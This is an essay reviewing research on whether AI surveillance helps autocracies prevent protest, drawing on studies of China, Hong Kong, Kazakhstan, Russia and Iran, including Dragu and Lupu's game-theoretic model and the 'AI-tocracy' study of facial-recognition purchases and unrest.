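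Adapting to surveillance also makes opposition harder. A coded invitation reaches fewer people than a plain one, and organisers without phones have trouble changing a meeting place. Trying to hide can also attract attention, as a phone that went offline could in Xinjiang. Censors adapt too. In September 2025 a live broadcast picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. Law recounts that a user of WeChat, China's main messaging app, then sent a colleague a joke about immortality that never arrived.

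Self-censorship creates a different problem. If nobody dares to write what they think, software has few examples of dissent to learn from. The political scientist Eddie Yang calls this the authoritarian data problem. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) compares software trained on two Chinese-language encyclopedias, the censored Baidu Baike and the uncensored Wikipedia. The two versions learned very different associations for subjects such as democracy, freedom and collective action.

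Yang, in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, tested whether repression makes automatic censorship less accurate. According to Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, Yang scored 10 million Weibo posts with a Chinese social media company's own model of political sensitivity. Yang found that accuracy fell as repression increased, especially during political crises, when a government would need it most. Adding more censored posts to the training data barely helped, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter helped significantly because they contained opinions that people in China did not dare to publish.

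The Twitter result suggests that the regime could partly solve this problem with foreign data. Language models are trained on text from much of the world, including uncensored discussion in Chinese, and Lee and colleagues found that such models could infer political views without special training data. Law doubts that foreign data would be enough, because people inside China use slang and allusions that rarely appear on Western platforms. He advises Chinese citizens who post abroad to write plainly, so that censors cannot collect examples of coded speech from them.

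Yang's experiment was about deciding which posts to delete. Predicting who will organise opposition instead requires records of people who went on to organise it, and a state that prevents most opposition will have few such records. But the state can look at people's travel, purchases and contacts as well as what they say, and this behaviour is harder to fake than a social media post.

A ruler can also get better data by tolerating some criticism. Qin and colleagues found 382,000 Weibo posts from 2009 to 2013 that used words associated with violent conflict and more than 2.5 million that used words associated with protest. People who wrote such posts did not disappear from the data sooner than other users, which suggests that the authorities rarely closed their accounts. This tolerance kept people talking where officials could read their posts, but it also let other citizens learn about protests.

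### What honest answers predicted in Hong Kong

Until Beijing imposed a national security law in 2020, people in Hong Kong could protest legally and talk about it fairly openly. In *The Fundamental Determinants of Protest Participation*, Cantoni, Heizlsperger and colleagues (2022) surveyed between 599 and 950 local students a year at one university from 2016 to 2019. They asked the students about their personality, background, willingness to take risks and concern for others, and whether they had joined a particular march.

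To check for preference falsification, the researchers asked some students directly whether they supported independence for Hong Kong. They gave other students a list of statements and asked only how many they agreed with, so nobody could tell which ones. Some lists included independence, and the difference in the average count between lists with and without it gave a second estimate of support. The two estimates were close, which suggests that students were not hiding their opinions.

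Even with honest answers, personal traits predicted little. Students who were more willing to take risks, or more inclined to return favours, were more likely to march in June 2019. But each trait alone accounted for no more than about 3 per cent of the variation in turnout, and family income and status accounted for almost none. Messages and contacts might have predicted more, but the survey did not cover them.

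Circumstances made a much larger difference. Between 1.3 and 4.8 per cent of the students joined the marches of 2016 to 2018, but 40.3 per cent joined the march on 9 June 2019 against a bill that would have allowed extradition to mainland China. Police in 2018 could have had an accurate record of a student's character and still failed to predict that she would march, because her decision depended on a bill that the government had not yet proposed.

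Whether someone protests could also depend on other people. Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Protests as Strategic Games*, note that social scientists have long thought people decide whether to protest partly based on how many others they expect to come. Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2020), in *Persistent Political Engagement*, gave randomly chosen Hong Kong students an indirect incentive to attend one protest. This made them more likely to attend later protests only if enough people in their social network had also received the incentive. Data on friendships might therefore improve a forecast, but whether a person will protest isn't a fixed fact that his file could contain.

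These results apply mainly to people who join a crowd. A ruler may care more about the few who organise one, and some of them will already have a record of activism. Finding those people is closer to recognising a known suspect than to predicting who will dissent.

### The Henan health codes and the White Paper protests

Anastasopoulos and Lian take their main evidence from China's controls during the Covid-19 pandemic. A phone app gave each person a green, yellow or red health code, which could determine whether they were allowed to travel, enter public places or leave home. Some people received red codes and had to quarantine without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal.

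In April 2022 four rural banks in Henan province stopped letting customers withdraw their money. Hundreds of depositors travelled to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to demand answers, and found that their health codes had turned red. Sixth Tone, a Shanghai news site, reported that 1,317 depositors had been given red codes. According to Shanghai Daily's *Red card for officials over Henan red code drama*, two senior officials decided to issue the codes and instructed three others to do it. Some depositors' codes were still green when they arrived, but turned red after the authorities identified them as bank customers with a grievance. The city punished the five officials, but Sixth Tone reported the following month that depositors were still getting red codes.

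The affair supports the claim that officials will abuse such a system, but it shows little about prediction, because the officials chose to restrict members of a group with an obvious grievance. A state can also avoid the problem of rare opponents this way. Among people travelling to Zhengzhou about their frozen savings, the share who intended to protest was far higher than ten in a million, so the officials did not need an accurate test. Even so, only 446 of the 1,317 were in the city, and a protest over the frozen accounts ended in violence that July.

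The larger protests came in the autumn of 2022. In October banners attacking Xi Jinping appeared on a bridge in Beijing. In November people in several cities demonstrated against lockdowns, holding up blank sheets of paper so that censors would have no forbidden words to find. On 7 December the government announced its most sweeping relaxation of Covid rules, while the police detained or pressured some of the demonstrators. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this pattern "threshold whiplash", in which a regime tightens control until people react, then abruptly loosens it.

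The White Paper protests show that a state with extensive surveillance failed to prevent simultaneous demonstrations by people who shared a grievance. The later visits and detentions show that it could still find many of them. The protests are weaker evidence about calibration, because the government was relaxing a lockdown policy, not the threshold of software that looked for dissidents, and it was also under economic strain. The public also doesn't know what the police had forecast. The police may have missed the danger, or seen it and been unable to stop so many people at once.

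Judging prediction by famous protests also makes it look worse than it is. Protests that the police fail to prevent, such as those in Iran in 2022, are much better known than those they prevent. The Chengdu case is unusual because the organisers had published their plans and residents of Kunming held a similar protest on the same day, so outsiders could see roughly what the government had prevented.

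## How surveillance stops opposition before it forms

Police can prevent protests without predicting who will protest if people are afraid to join. A woman might be willing to pay 50 dollars to have her name on a petition but stand to lose 20,000 dollars if her employer dismissed her for signing. She will stay silent if she thinks signing raises her chance of dismissal by more than 1 in 400. Dismissing three in every thousand signatories would deter her and everyone with the same stakes. If they believed the risk was that high, employers might not have to dismiss anyone.

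This kind of deterrence works on people the police never identify. Lawyers and social scientists call it a chilling effect when people avoid lawful behaviour for fear that it will look suspicious. The most common form is self-censorship, which *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest, 2025) describes as voluntarily moderating one's behaviour to comply with authority.

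A ruler who wants to deter people has a reason to let them see that he is watching. *Under Watchful Eyes* (Guo, 2024) contrasts the Stasi's secret operations with surveillance in Chinese cities, where signs announce the cameras at busy junctions and in crowded places.

### A game between a government and its opponents

Technology that helps a government watch its opponents often helps them organise too. A group chat can bring thousands of people to a square, but it can also give the police a list of who was invited. In *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, Dragu and Lupu (2020) built a game-theoretic model to work out which side gains.

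In the model, a government chooses how much effort, r, to put into preventive repression. At the same time, an opposition group chooses how much effort, p, to put into organising protests, strikes or riots. The government stops the group before it can organise with probability S(r). Otherwise, the group brings the government down with probability G(p). The government therefore falls with probability [1 − S(r)]G(p).

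Holding power is worth 1 to the government and losing it is worth 0, while the opposition gets 1 if the government falls and 0 if it survives. Each side also pays a cost, C, for its effort. The costs depend on the level of technology, t, so the payoffs are

Government: 1 − G(p)[1 − S(r)] − C(r, t)

Opposition: G(p)[1 − S(r)] − C(p, t).

The two cost functions can differ, but in both, each additional unit of effort costs more than the last, and better technology lowers the cost of every unit.

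Each side increases its effort until the cost of one more unit equals the gain. More repression helps the government only if the opposition would otherwise have won, so the gain from an extra unit is S′(r)G(p), where S′(r) is the resulting increase in the chance of stopping the group. This gain grows with p, so the government represses more when it expects more organising. More organising helps the opposition only if the police have not already broken up the group, so its gain from an extra unit is G′(p)[1 − S(r)]. This gain shrinks as r grows, so the opposition organises less when it expects more repression. Because these responses go in opposite directions, there is only one pair of efforts at which neither side wants to change.

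Better technology always increases preventive repression, and with it the chance that the government stops an opposition group early. The technology makes repression easier, but it also makes it easier for the opposition to organise, which gives the government more reason to act early.

The technology makes organising easier for the opposition, but it also leads the group to expect more repression, which makes organising less worthwhile. Dragu and Lupu call this discouragement the technology's chilling effect. It can be weaker or stronger than the benefit of easier organising, so the opposition may try harder or give up sooner, and the government may become more or less likely to fall.

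### A worked example

Dragu and Lupu also solve a simple case, in which S(r) = r, G(p) = p, and the costs are r²/2t and p²/2t. One more unit of repression gains the government p and costs it r/t, so it chooses r = tp. One more unit of organising gains the opposition 1 − r and costs it p/t, so it chooses p = t(1 − r). Solving the two equations together gives

r = t²/(1 + t²) and p = t/(1 + t²),

and the government's chance of falling, p(1 − r), is t/(1 + t²)². The following values of t illustrate how the model behaves. They are not estimates for any country.

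| Technology, t | Repression, r | Organising, p | Chance that the government falls | Government's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.76 |

At low levels of technology, an improvement endangers the government, because the opposition's effort grows faster than the government can contain it. The danger peaks when the level of technology, t, is about 0.58, and further improvements make the government safer. Dragu and Lupu say the opposition starts to try less beyond this peak, but in their formula that happens only after t reaches 1. As t rises from 0.58 to 1, the opposition tries harder but becomes less likely to win.

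As t goes from 0.5 to 1, the government's overall chance of falling drops from 32 to 25 per cent, because it stops half of all opposition groups early, compared with a fifth before. But the chance that a group succeeds once it has managed to organise rises from 40 to 50 per cent. A researcher who studied only protests that took place would therefore wrongly conclude that technology was helping the opposition.

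A fall in state violence can be misleading in the same way. Massacres and mass arrests usually follow protests that the government failed to prevent, so preventing more protests would reduce this violence even if the government respected human rights no more than before.

The government is much less likely to fall at t = 2 than at t = 0.25, but its payoff is about the same because its spending on repression rises from almost nothing to 0.16.

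### Technology that helps only one side

Facial recognition is of little use to an opposition group. Dragu and Lupu model this by letting the level of technology, t, lower only the government's costs. In the simple case, the government's chance of falling becomes 1/(1 + t)², which drops from 44 per cent at t = 0.5 to 25 per cent at t = 1 and 11 per cent at t = 2. The technology does not endanger the government even at an early stage.

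A messaging app such as WhatsApp may help only the opposition if the government could already monitor or shut down the network that carries it. Preventive repression still rises, because the government expects more organising and responds to it. The chance of downfall is t/(1 + t)², which rises until t = 1 and then falls, but the government is always worse off than without the app. A government that can choose would therefore block the app and buy surveillance cameras. Dragu and Lupu note that China and Russia have well-developed means of making such choices.

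Most AI surveillance resembles the cameras more than the app, so the model predicts it will protect autocrats. General-purpose AI is harder to classify, because organisers can also use a language model to write leaflets or plan a campaign. Nobody can measure t for a real country, so the model cannot show whether that country has passed the dangerous stage.

The model also leaves out some ways in which repression can go wrong. For example, the police never arrest a harmless person, and nobody joins the opposition out of anger at the police. Whether people notice the surveillance makes no difference either. Dragu and Lupu find the same result in a version where the opposition sees only an imprecise signal of how much repression there is, because the opposition has already worked out what the government will do and ignores the signal. The signs beside Chinese cameras would therefore have no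 effect in the model, but they can deter real people, who may not have thought about the cameras until they see a sign.

### When surveillance encourages dissent

In Dragu and Lupu's model, the opposition wants only to remove the government, and the government learns nothing from its protests. In Nandong's *State surveillance and collective dissent*, the government has to decide whether to repress without knowing how satisfied people are with the status quo. Through surveillance, it learns something about their satisfaction as well as about who the dissidents are.

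In Nandong's model, citizens expect a better-informed government to repress more, so surveillance can create a climate of fear. But it can increase dissent if citizens have access to the same public information. Some citizens protest to draw the government's attention to a political or economic problem, and they have more reason to do so if the government is watching.

Suppose a chemical plant has poisoned a river and everyone in the nearest town has read about it. Complaining on social media achieves little unless officials look there. If they read every post, a complaint will reach them, and each resident can guess that many neighbours will complain too. Nandong finds that such coordination distorts what the government learns and reduces the repression citizens should expect. Without shared news, each resident would know only that she felt ill, and fear would be more likely to keep her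 quiet.

The two models differ mainly in whether dissenters want something the government might be willing to give them. Being noticed helps people complaining about a polluted river but not people planning to overthrow the ruler. The same surveillance could therefore lead to more complaints about pollution and fewer movements against the regime, so a rise in complaints would not show that deterrence had failed.

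Surveillance can also provoke opposition by making people angry. *Does State Repression Spark Protests?* (Hager and Krakowski, 2022) uses formerly classified files from Communist Poland to compare places with and without secret police officers. Places with officers had more protests but less sabotage. Because the secret police may have sent officers where they already expected trouble, the paper uses an instrumental variable, something that affected a place's exposure to surveillance but should be unrelated to how rebellious the place already was. Interviews and archives pointed to widespread anger at the surveillance, and suggested that protesters avoided sabotage to show bystanders and the authorities that their motives were political.

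Cameras may cause less resentment than the Polish officers who watched people in person. Xu (2020), in *The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance*, ran a survey experiment with more than 500 students at two Chinese universities. Both kinds of surveillance discouraged civic participation, because students feared that the state would single them out. Digital surveillance did less damage to their trust in one another and to the regime's legitimacy, which Xu attributes to the lack of a human agent intruding on private life. If this holds outside universities, a state that replaces informers with software could preserve much of the fear that deters participation while causing less anger.

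### A reminder of surveillance in Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan's citizens have good reason to think the state is watching them. They must register their SIM cards with an identity document, and in 2019 the government made people install a certificate that would let it decrypt traffic passing through the country's largest internet provider. The certificate was active for only about three weeks. In January 2022 the authorities suppressed mass protests against corruption and inequality, killing hundreds of people and arresting thousands.

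*Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa, 2026) tested whether reminding people of surveillance would make them keep their opinions to themselves. In November 2023 a Kazakh research organisation recruited people through social media advertisements, and 5,025 of them completed an online survey and passed its quality checks. Each participant read one of three introductions, assigned at random. One contained only standard instructions, another added that the government might be able to access information about people's online activity, and the third promised that encryption would keep their answers confidential.

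Everyone then answered four questions, in random order, about whether an action was justified. Three were politically sensitive and covered joining protests for political change, helping Russia avoid Western sanctions, and Russia waging its war in Ukraine. The fourth, about working more than 50 hours a week, tested whether the introductions also affected answers to harmless questions. People could choose "justified", "not justified" or "prefer not to answer".

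The reminder increased refusals to answer the sensitive questions by 3.3 percentage points on average. About 30 per cent of people who saw only the standard instructions refused, so most of the refusals would have happened without the reminder. It did not affect answers about working hours. Most of the effect came from the question about protests, where refusals rose from 28.6 to 32.6 per cent. The change was not statistically significant for the question about sanctions and only marginally significant for the one about the war.

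Critics of official positions may have been more likely than others to withhold their opinions after the reminder. The share who said the war was "not justified" fell from 43.3 to 39.2 per cent, while the share who said it was "justified" rose slightly, from 25.1 to 26.0 per cent. Among those who gave an opinion, support for the war therefore appears to rise from 37 to 40 per cent, although the reminder gave nobody a reason to support it more. Part of this could be chance. A ruler who relied on such a survey would still be making the mistake Wintrobe described, because fear would have changed the answers.

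The reminder raised refusals by 6.1 points among people who followed foreign media, compared with 0.9 points among everyone else. Karpa suggests that well-informed people know better which opinions are dangerous. But people who followed only domestic media refused more often to begin with, so there may have been fewer of them left whom a reminder could affect. University education, another sign of being well informed, made no statistically significant difference to the effect.

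The promise of encryption had almost no effect. Karpa suggests that people react more strongly to losing privacy than to gaining it, or that the promise was a weaker message than the warning. People in an autocracy may also doubt such promises. Whichever explanation is right, a government could frighten people more easily than a privacy tool could reassure them.

### Compliance that fades

Surveillance cameras stay up for years, much longer than a warning in a survey lasts. *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* (Chen and Zhan, 2026) examines the longer-term effects of surveillance in China. Two pilot surveillance projects happened to coincide with two national social surveys, so the researchers could treat the projects as a natural experiment. They also did fieldwork, and focused more on routine compliance, which depends on people watching their own behaviour and one another's,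 than on the deterrence of opponents.

New surveillance significantly increased compliance, but the effect then diminished, and strengthening the surveillance did not keep compliance at the level it first reached. Chen and Zhan explain this by habituation and by people revising their estimates of the risk. Such revision could happen quickly. Suppose a driver initially thinks he has a 1 in 10 chance of a fine each time he parks illegally, and holds this belief as firmly as if he had seen one fine in ten attempts. After 30 attempts without a fine, his estimate falls to 1 in 40, or 2.5 per cent.

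Fear of political punishment may last longer than the effect of new cameras on routine compliance, because people have fewer chances to learn that the fear is exaggerated. Someone who never criticises the government doesn't find out whether she could have done so safely. She may learn from what happens to others, but one widely publicised arrest can outweigh many criticisms that went unpunished. The finding about routine compliance suggests that rulers cannot rely on new cameras alone to keep people obedient, but it does not show that fear of protesting fades at the same rate.

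The same process could make deterrence harder to maintain. If people stop believing in punishments they never see, the police have to carry some out, which requires finding the right people. Nandong similarly finds that how well advanced surveillance works depends on how much repression people expect.

### Which kinds of surveillance people oppose

Chinese citizens generally tell researchers that they support state surveillance. In *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, Chen and Zhan (2025) tested whether people still support surveillance when they think about how the state might use it. They ran two online experiments in March and April 2023, with 1,049 and 1,084 people from the user pools of different survey companies. Most participants were young.

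All participants read that cameras and digital tracking help to catch criminals and control epidemics. The first group read only this. The second group also read that the state could now collect and analyse citizens' daily activities. The third group instead read that the state had used these tools against people it saw as threats, and the fourth group read all three statements. The description of repression used real cases from state media, including the use of health codes against bank depositors.

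Participants then rated four kinds of surveillance from 1 (strongly oppose) to 4 (strongly support). The averages below cover all groups, and the last column shows how much reading both additions changed support, as a percentage of the average.

| Kind of surveillance | Average rating | Fall in support after reading both additions |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras in public places | about 3.35 | 4% |
| Cameras in residential areas | about 3.30 | 5.4% |
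| Tracking a phone's location | about 2.7 | 11.6% |
| Analysing messages, searches and purchases | about 2.2 | 12.6% |

People therefore objected much more to phone monitoring than to cameras, even though both can reveal where someone has been. Information about repression reduced support more than information about monitoring did, perhaps because people already knew the state was watching them but had thought less about what it might do to them personally. Communist Party members were relatively tolerant of monitoring but reacted strongly to the information about repression.

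Chen and Zhan conclude that a state which pushes surveillance too far may cross a "resistance threshold". But the threshold they found is in approval, and participants did not have to do anything about the surveillance they disliked. Support for cameras remained high even among people who had just read about their political misuse. A resident who learns about phone monitoring and dislikes it may sign a petition against it, but the same knowledge may convince her that her phone is dangerous and make her more careful and obedient.

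The results help explain why a government might advertise its street cameras but be more discreet about reading messages. Cameras can deter people without making the government much less popular. With phone surveillance, the ruler has to choose between disclosing it to deter people and hiding it to keep their approval.

### From survey answers to the street

Declining to answer a survey question is a small act of self-censorship. Participants in Kazakhstan lost nothing by declining, since they still received their payment of about $1.50. People who join a protest can lose their jobs or their lives, but may also gain the satisfaction of acting with others. A 3.3-point effect on survey answers could therefore correspond to a much larger effect on protest, or to none.

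The effect of surveillance on protest depends partly on who falls silent. Only a few per cent of people join an ordinary march, as the Hong Kong surveys showed, so silencing 3 per cent of the population could remove most of the marchers or almost none. In Kuran's model, losing the people who are willing to protest when few others do can prevent the first protest and those that would have followed. The reaction of foreign-media users in Kazakhstan makes this more worrying if they are also the people most likely to start a protest, but the survey did not follow anyone long enough to find out.

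The experiments also measure only the effect of a reminder. Every participant already lived under surveillance, so the comparison group may have been cautious too, and the difference between the groups can understate how much surveillance as a whole restrains people. Participants answered immediately after reading the reminder, so the results may also overstate how long its effect lasts.

*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a paper presented at a conference in August 2026, avoids these problems by looking at protests themselves. The researchers used computer vision to find cameras in 8.2 million street-view images from 577,637 locations in China, then compared the cameras' positions with those of 136,330 protests. Cameras suppressed protest in the most heavily watched places, but only within 200 metres. Some protests appeared to move to places 200 to 400 metres away, and cities with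 more cameras did not reliably have fewer protests overall.

Cities with more capacity for facial recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. The researchers attribute this to police finding organisers and intervening before a protest could grow. If they are right, identifying people prevents more protests than visible cameras do. This is only a correlation, however, and cities that buy facial recognition may differ in other ways. Deterrence may also play a part, because organisers who know that the police can recognise them may decide not to try.

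Protest counts can also miss opposition that has changed form. Çetinkaya and Lubrani argue in *When Visibility Becomes a Liability* (2026) that surveillance has made visible protest riskier without ending protest, and that people are turning to forms that make them harder to identify. Such protests may be safer for participants, but they make it harder for other discontented people to see how many agree with them.

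## Whether AI surveillance has reduced unrest

In the street-view study, cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, but they may also have differed in other ways. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the effect of the technology from the reasons for buying it in *AI-tocracy*.

They combined three kinds of records on China. They measured unrest with GDELT, a database of events extracted from news reports around the world. GDELT listed 9,267 local protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. To track purchases, they searched nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for sales by 7,837 facial-recognition firms, and found 28,023 contracts with the police and other public security bodies. In one, from August 2018, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people. They used official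 registrations to measure how much new software each firm produced.

### Why more AI can go with more protests

The police bought more facial recognition after unrest. In a prefecture, 18.5 more events of unrest in one quarter (one standard deviation) led to roughly 0.7 more AI contracts in the next quarter (about 0.2 standard deviations). The average prefecture signed 1.7 contracts a quarter.

Purchases were only slightly higher just before unrest, which suggests the police were reacting to it. They also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, police departments hired fewer people, and more of their recruits did desk work instead of patrols. This is some evidence that AI replaces police labour, at least on the street.

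The police buy AI where people protest, so a simple comparison of prefectures could show more unrest in places with more facial recognition even if the technology reduced unrest. Comparing each prefecture with its own past doesn't solve the problem, since unrest in one quarter makes unrest in the next more likely.

### Using the weather

The police cannot control the weather, which can affect protest by keeping people at home, making it harder to deploy officers, or causing hardship that people then protest about. Beraja and colleagues took 18 weather measurements, such as rainfall, wind and visibility, from the station nearest to each of 344 prefectures. They combined these with one another and with whether there was unrest elsewhere in China on the same day. They then used a statistical method called LASSO to select the combinations that best predicted local unrest. One of the strongest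 predictors was thunder on a day with unrest elsewhere.

This gave a prediction, W, of how favourable conditions were to unrest in each prefecture and quarter. The researchers then estimated

Unrest = aA + bW + c(W × A) + controls,

where A is the amount of facial-recognition AI that the local police had bought by the previous quarter. The number b is the increase in unrest that favourable weather brings in a prefecture with an average amount of AI, and c is how much that increase changes when the police have more. If the technology helps to prevent protests, c should be negative. The controls remove lasting differences between prefectures and anything that affected the whole country in the same quarter. They also allow for local differences in economic output, population or government revenue.

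In one version, b was 0.92 and c was −0.23. With an average amount of AI, weather one standard deviation more favourable to unrest increased unrest by 0.92 standard deviations, or about 17 events. With one standard deviation more AI, the increase was 0.69 standard deviations, or about 13 events, so the additional AI cut the effect of the weather by a quarter.

Facial recognition appeared to work better alongside new cameras. Beraja and colleagues write that a one-standard-deviation increase in the two together halved the effect of favourable weather, though their coefficients imply a cut of 62 to 70 per cent. Cameras alone had no detectable effect. That makes sense if the police need to identify protesters, and it is consistent with the street-view study, in which cameras suppressed protest only nearby.

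The estimates do not show how the technology reduced unrest. The police may have arrested organisers, or people may have stayed at home because they expected the police to recognise them.

### How far to trust the result

Prefectures that buy a lot of AI may simply be better governed. To check this, Beraja and colleagues repeated the analysis with AI bought by public bodies outside the security services, such as hospitals, schools and banks. This AI made no statistically significant difference to the effect of the weather. Recent unrest, which might have led to a general crackdown, and the promotion prospects of local leaders also made no statistically significant difference. The main result barely changed when they allowed for police hiring.

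These checks rule out several other explanations, but the police still chose how much AI to buy. A department that buys facial recognition, for example, may also recruit more informers, who don't appear in a procurement database.

The estimate is also imprecise. In two of the four versions of the analysis, the result was significant only at the 10 per cent level, meaning that chance alone would produce a result that strong between 5 and 10 per cent of the time. The other two versions met the usual 5 per cent standard. In the version with all the controls, the margin of error runs from about a 2 per cent to about a 54 per cent reduction in the effect of the weather.

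On average, only a quarter of the events counted as unrest were protests. About 30 per cent were demands and about 45 per cent were threats, such as a threat to boycott something. Counts based on news reports can also fall because journalists report less, and a local government that buys facial recognition may also put more pressure on the press. Beraja and colleagues answer that censors have generally not targeted news of local unrest, and that their counts closely match those from other sources, including Radio Free Asia, a broadcaster funded by the United States. Censorship should also have affected protests, demands and threats differently, since they differ in how sensitive they are, but the researchers found similar patterns for all three.

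The study found that weather favourable to protest increased unrest less where the police had more AI, but it gives no reliable estimate of how many protests facial recognition has prevented in total. In a quarter with average weather, one standard deviation more AI was associated with only 0.008 standard deviations less unrest, or about 0.15 of an event. When the weather was unfavourable to protest, the equation predicts slightly more unrest where the police had more AI, though that difference was not statistically significant. For AI and cameras together, unrest in average weather was higher by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The likely reason is that the police buy equipment where unrest is already high, so these figures probably understate how much the technology reduces it.

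Beraja told MIT's news office that the research suggests the technology is "effective in chilling unrest" (Dizikes 2023, *How an "AI-tocracy" emerges*). But in the paper, Beraja and colleagues write that they do not think China's political stability rests mainly on AI, at least not yet, and that AI is one component of the state's coercive power. Their data end in 2020, before the police had language models to read messages or search video.

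The study comes close to holding discontent constant, which is its main contribution to the argument about surveillance and government performance. Thunder does not usually change what people think of their rulers, so a weaker response to it suggests that fewer people are acting on grievances they already have. This is the best evidence so far that AI surveillance lowers the risk of unrest at a given level of discontent. However, it mostly concerns local disputes, few of which threaten the Communist Party's hold on power.

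### What police contracts do for the industry

Autocracies often struggle to innovate, because entrepreneurs fear that the state will seize what they build and rulers fear that new technology may threaten them. Facial recognition could be an exception. A firm that wins a police contract may gain access to a lot of government data, such as video from street cameras. It can use this data to train its software, then use what it has learned in products for shops or offices.

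Beraja and colleagues studied firms whose first government contract came from a public security agency in a prefecture with above-median unrest in the previous quarter. Two years later, these firms had produced about 10 more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6 per cent. About half the additional products were for commercial customers. Before the contracts, the firms had not been producing more software than others or increasing their output faster.

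To check whether any government contract would have helped, the researchers compared these firms with others whose first contract came from a different part of government in similarly restless places. The police contracts led to about 10 more products than the other contracts did. When the researchers allowed for firm size and contract value, the difference fell to about four and was no longer statistically significant. It was still significant, however, when they used unrest predicted from the weather instead of actual unrest. They also argue that allowing for contract value removes part of the effect they want to measure, since money is one of the things a contract provides.

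"AI-tocracy" refers to a cycle in which unrest leads the police to buy AI, the purchases help firms develop better AI, and the better AI strengthens the regime. The study has evidence that unrest led to purchases, that firms then produced more software, and that favourable weather had a smaller effect on unrest. It does not test whether the new software controlled unrest better than the old. The number of products is a poor measure of their quality, and the researchers could not tell whether facial recognition grew at the expense of other kinds of AI.

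### Who buys surveillance technology abroad

Firms whose first contract came from the police in a prefecture with unrest were also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting than firms that started with another agency, which Beraja and colleagues describe as a tripling. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 AI trade deals between 2008 and 2021, collected from company announcements and news reports. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215.

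American deals went mainly to mature democracies, while Chinese deals were split almost equally between mature democracies and a group made up of autocracies and weak democracies. Surveillance AI was the only advanced technology that China was especially likely to sell to autocracies and weak democracies. American firms' refusal to sell does not seem to explain the difference. Only three of the 23 American companies in the data, IBM, Microsoft and Google, had announced restrictions on such sales, and the pattern existed before the first of these restrictions, which Microsoft announced in 2018.

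Autocracies and weak democracies bought more AI surveillance technology from China in years of unrest. One standard deviation more unrest raised their chance of making a deal by 7 to 10 percentage points in the same year, and there was no such increase before the unrest began. The researchers found no similar pattern for purchases from the United States, or for mature democracies buying from China. However, they defined unrest very broadly, counting expressions of disapproval and official investigations as well as protests and violence.

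These purchases show that governments expect surveillance to help them when people are restless. They may be wrong, because a ruler who has just faced a protest is easily persuaded to buy from a company that promises to prevent the next one.

### Whether importers stay in power longer

Beraja and colleagues examined whether surveillance AI helps regimes last. Among autocracies and weak democracies, they compared countries that had imported a lot of it in periods of high unrest with countries that had imported little. One of the 21 heavy importers became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 others.

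A difference this large could easily arise by chance. If six transitions fell at random among 44 countries, one or none would be among the 21 heavy importers about 11 per cent of the time. If one more heavy importer had become a democracy, the result would look much weaker.

Countries that imported more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest also saw a larger decline in the quality of their elections, as measured by such things as whether the opposition could run and whether the media were biased. They bought more Chinese weapons in years of unrest too. Beraja and colleagues therefore suggest that the imports and the worse elections may both result from a regime's decision to tighten its control. If a president bought cameras, banned the main opposition party, rearmed the police and stayed in office, it would be hard to say how much the cameras had helped.

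The comparison also counts only transitions to democracy, but a ruler can lose power in other ways. If a junta overthrew a president and took over his surveillance system, this would not count as a transition. The comparison is therefore evidence about whether countries democratise, and only indirectly about whether a particular ruler survives.

### One demonstrator in Moscow

Facial recognition is easier when the police are looking for one person. In 2019 the surveillance system on the Moscow metro identified Nikolay Glukhin, an activist who had demonstrated there alone, and the police detained him. He took his case to the European Court of Human Rights and won in 2023, as Anastasopoulos and Lian recount. Some Russian activists have tried to avoid recognition by wearing make-up.

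The case was not isolated. Beraja and colleagues cite a 2021 Bloomberg report, *In Moscow, Big Brother Is Watching and Recognizing Protesters*, as evidence that Russia uses the technology for political control. They also note that Russian and Chinese companies produced five of the ten most accurate facial-recognition algorithms in a US government test.

In Glukhin's case the police only had to find out who he was. Arresting him was reactive repression, but such arrests could also prevent protests if they silence the few people who, in Kuran's model, have to protest before others will join. The Moscow reports show that the police can identify individual protesters, but they don't show how many other people stayed at home as a result.

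### Iran from 2022 to 2026

In September 2022 Mahsa Amini, a 22-year-old Iranian Kurd, died in the custody of the "morality police", who had arrested her for allegedly breaking the rules on how to wear the hijab. Her death set off mass protests. The government put them down and then, according to Anastasopoulos and Lian, installed AI street cameras to detect women who broke the dress code. In March 2025 UN investigators also condemned the use of apps for repression, as Global Issues' *Iran protests* (2025) reported.

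The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2026) describes how enforcement worked. Women in Tehran, Gilan and Isfahan provinces received text messages telling them they had broken the law. But the state also relied heavily on people. In October 2025 an official in Tehran announced that 80,000 trained volunteers would monitor women's dress in public. Between June and October the authorities closed at least 50 cafés, restaurants and other businesses for serving women without a hijab. Many women continued to disobey, even though a camera could identify them.

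Repression had also become much harsher after Israel bombed Iran in June 2025. By August the police had announced the arrest of 21,000 "suspects". The authorities disconnected the SIM cards of journalists and human rights defenders who had apparently criticised the government online, which also cut them off from services such as banking. To be reconnected, people had to delete posts, publish messages of support for the government, or close their accounts.

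None of this prevented an uprising. On 28 December 2025 an economic crisis set off protests that soon spread to all 31 provinces. The government at first spoke of listening to the protesters. On the evening of 8 January, as millions of people took to the streets, it cut off the internet, mobile phones and landlines. The next day the country's National Security Council reportedly ordered the security forces to end the protests "without any restraint". Witnesses in Tehran and two nearby cities saw the forces fire on crowds with rifles, shotguns and heavy machine guns. The commander of the police special forces said his men had used no firearms.

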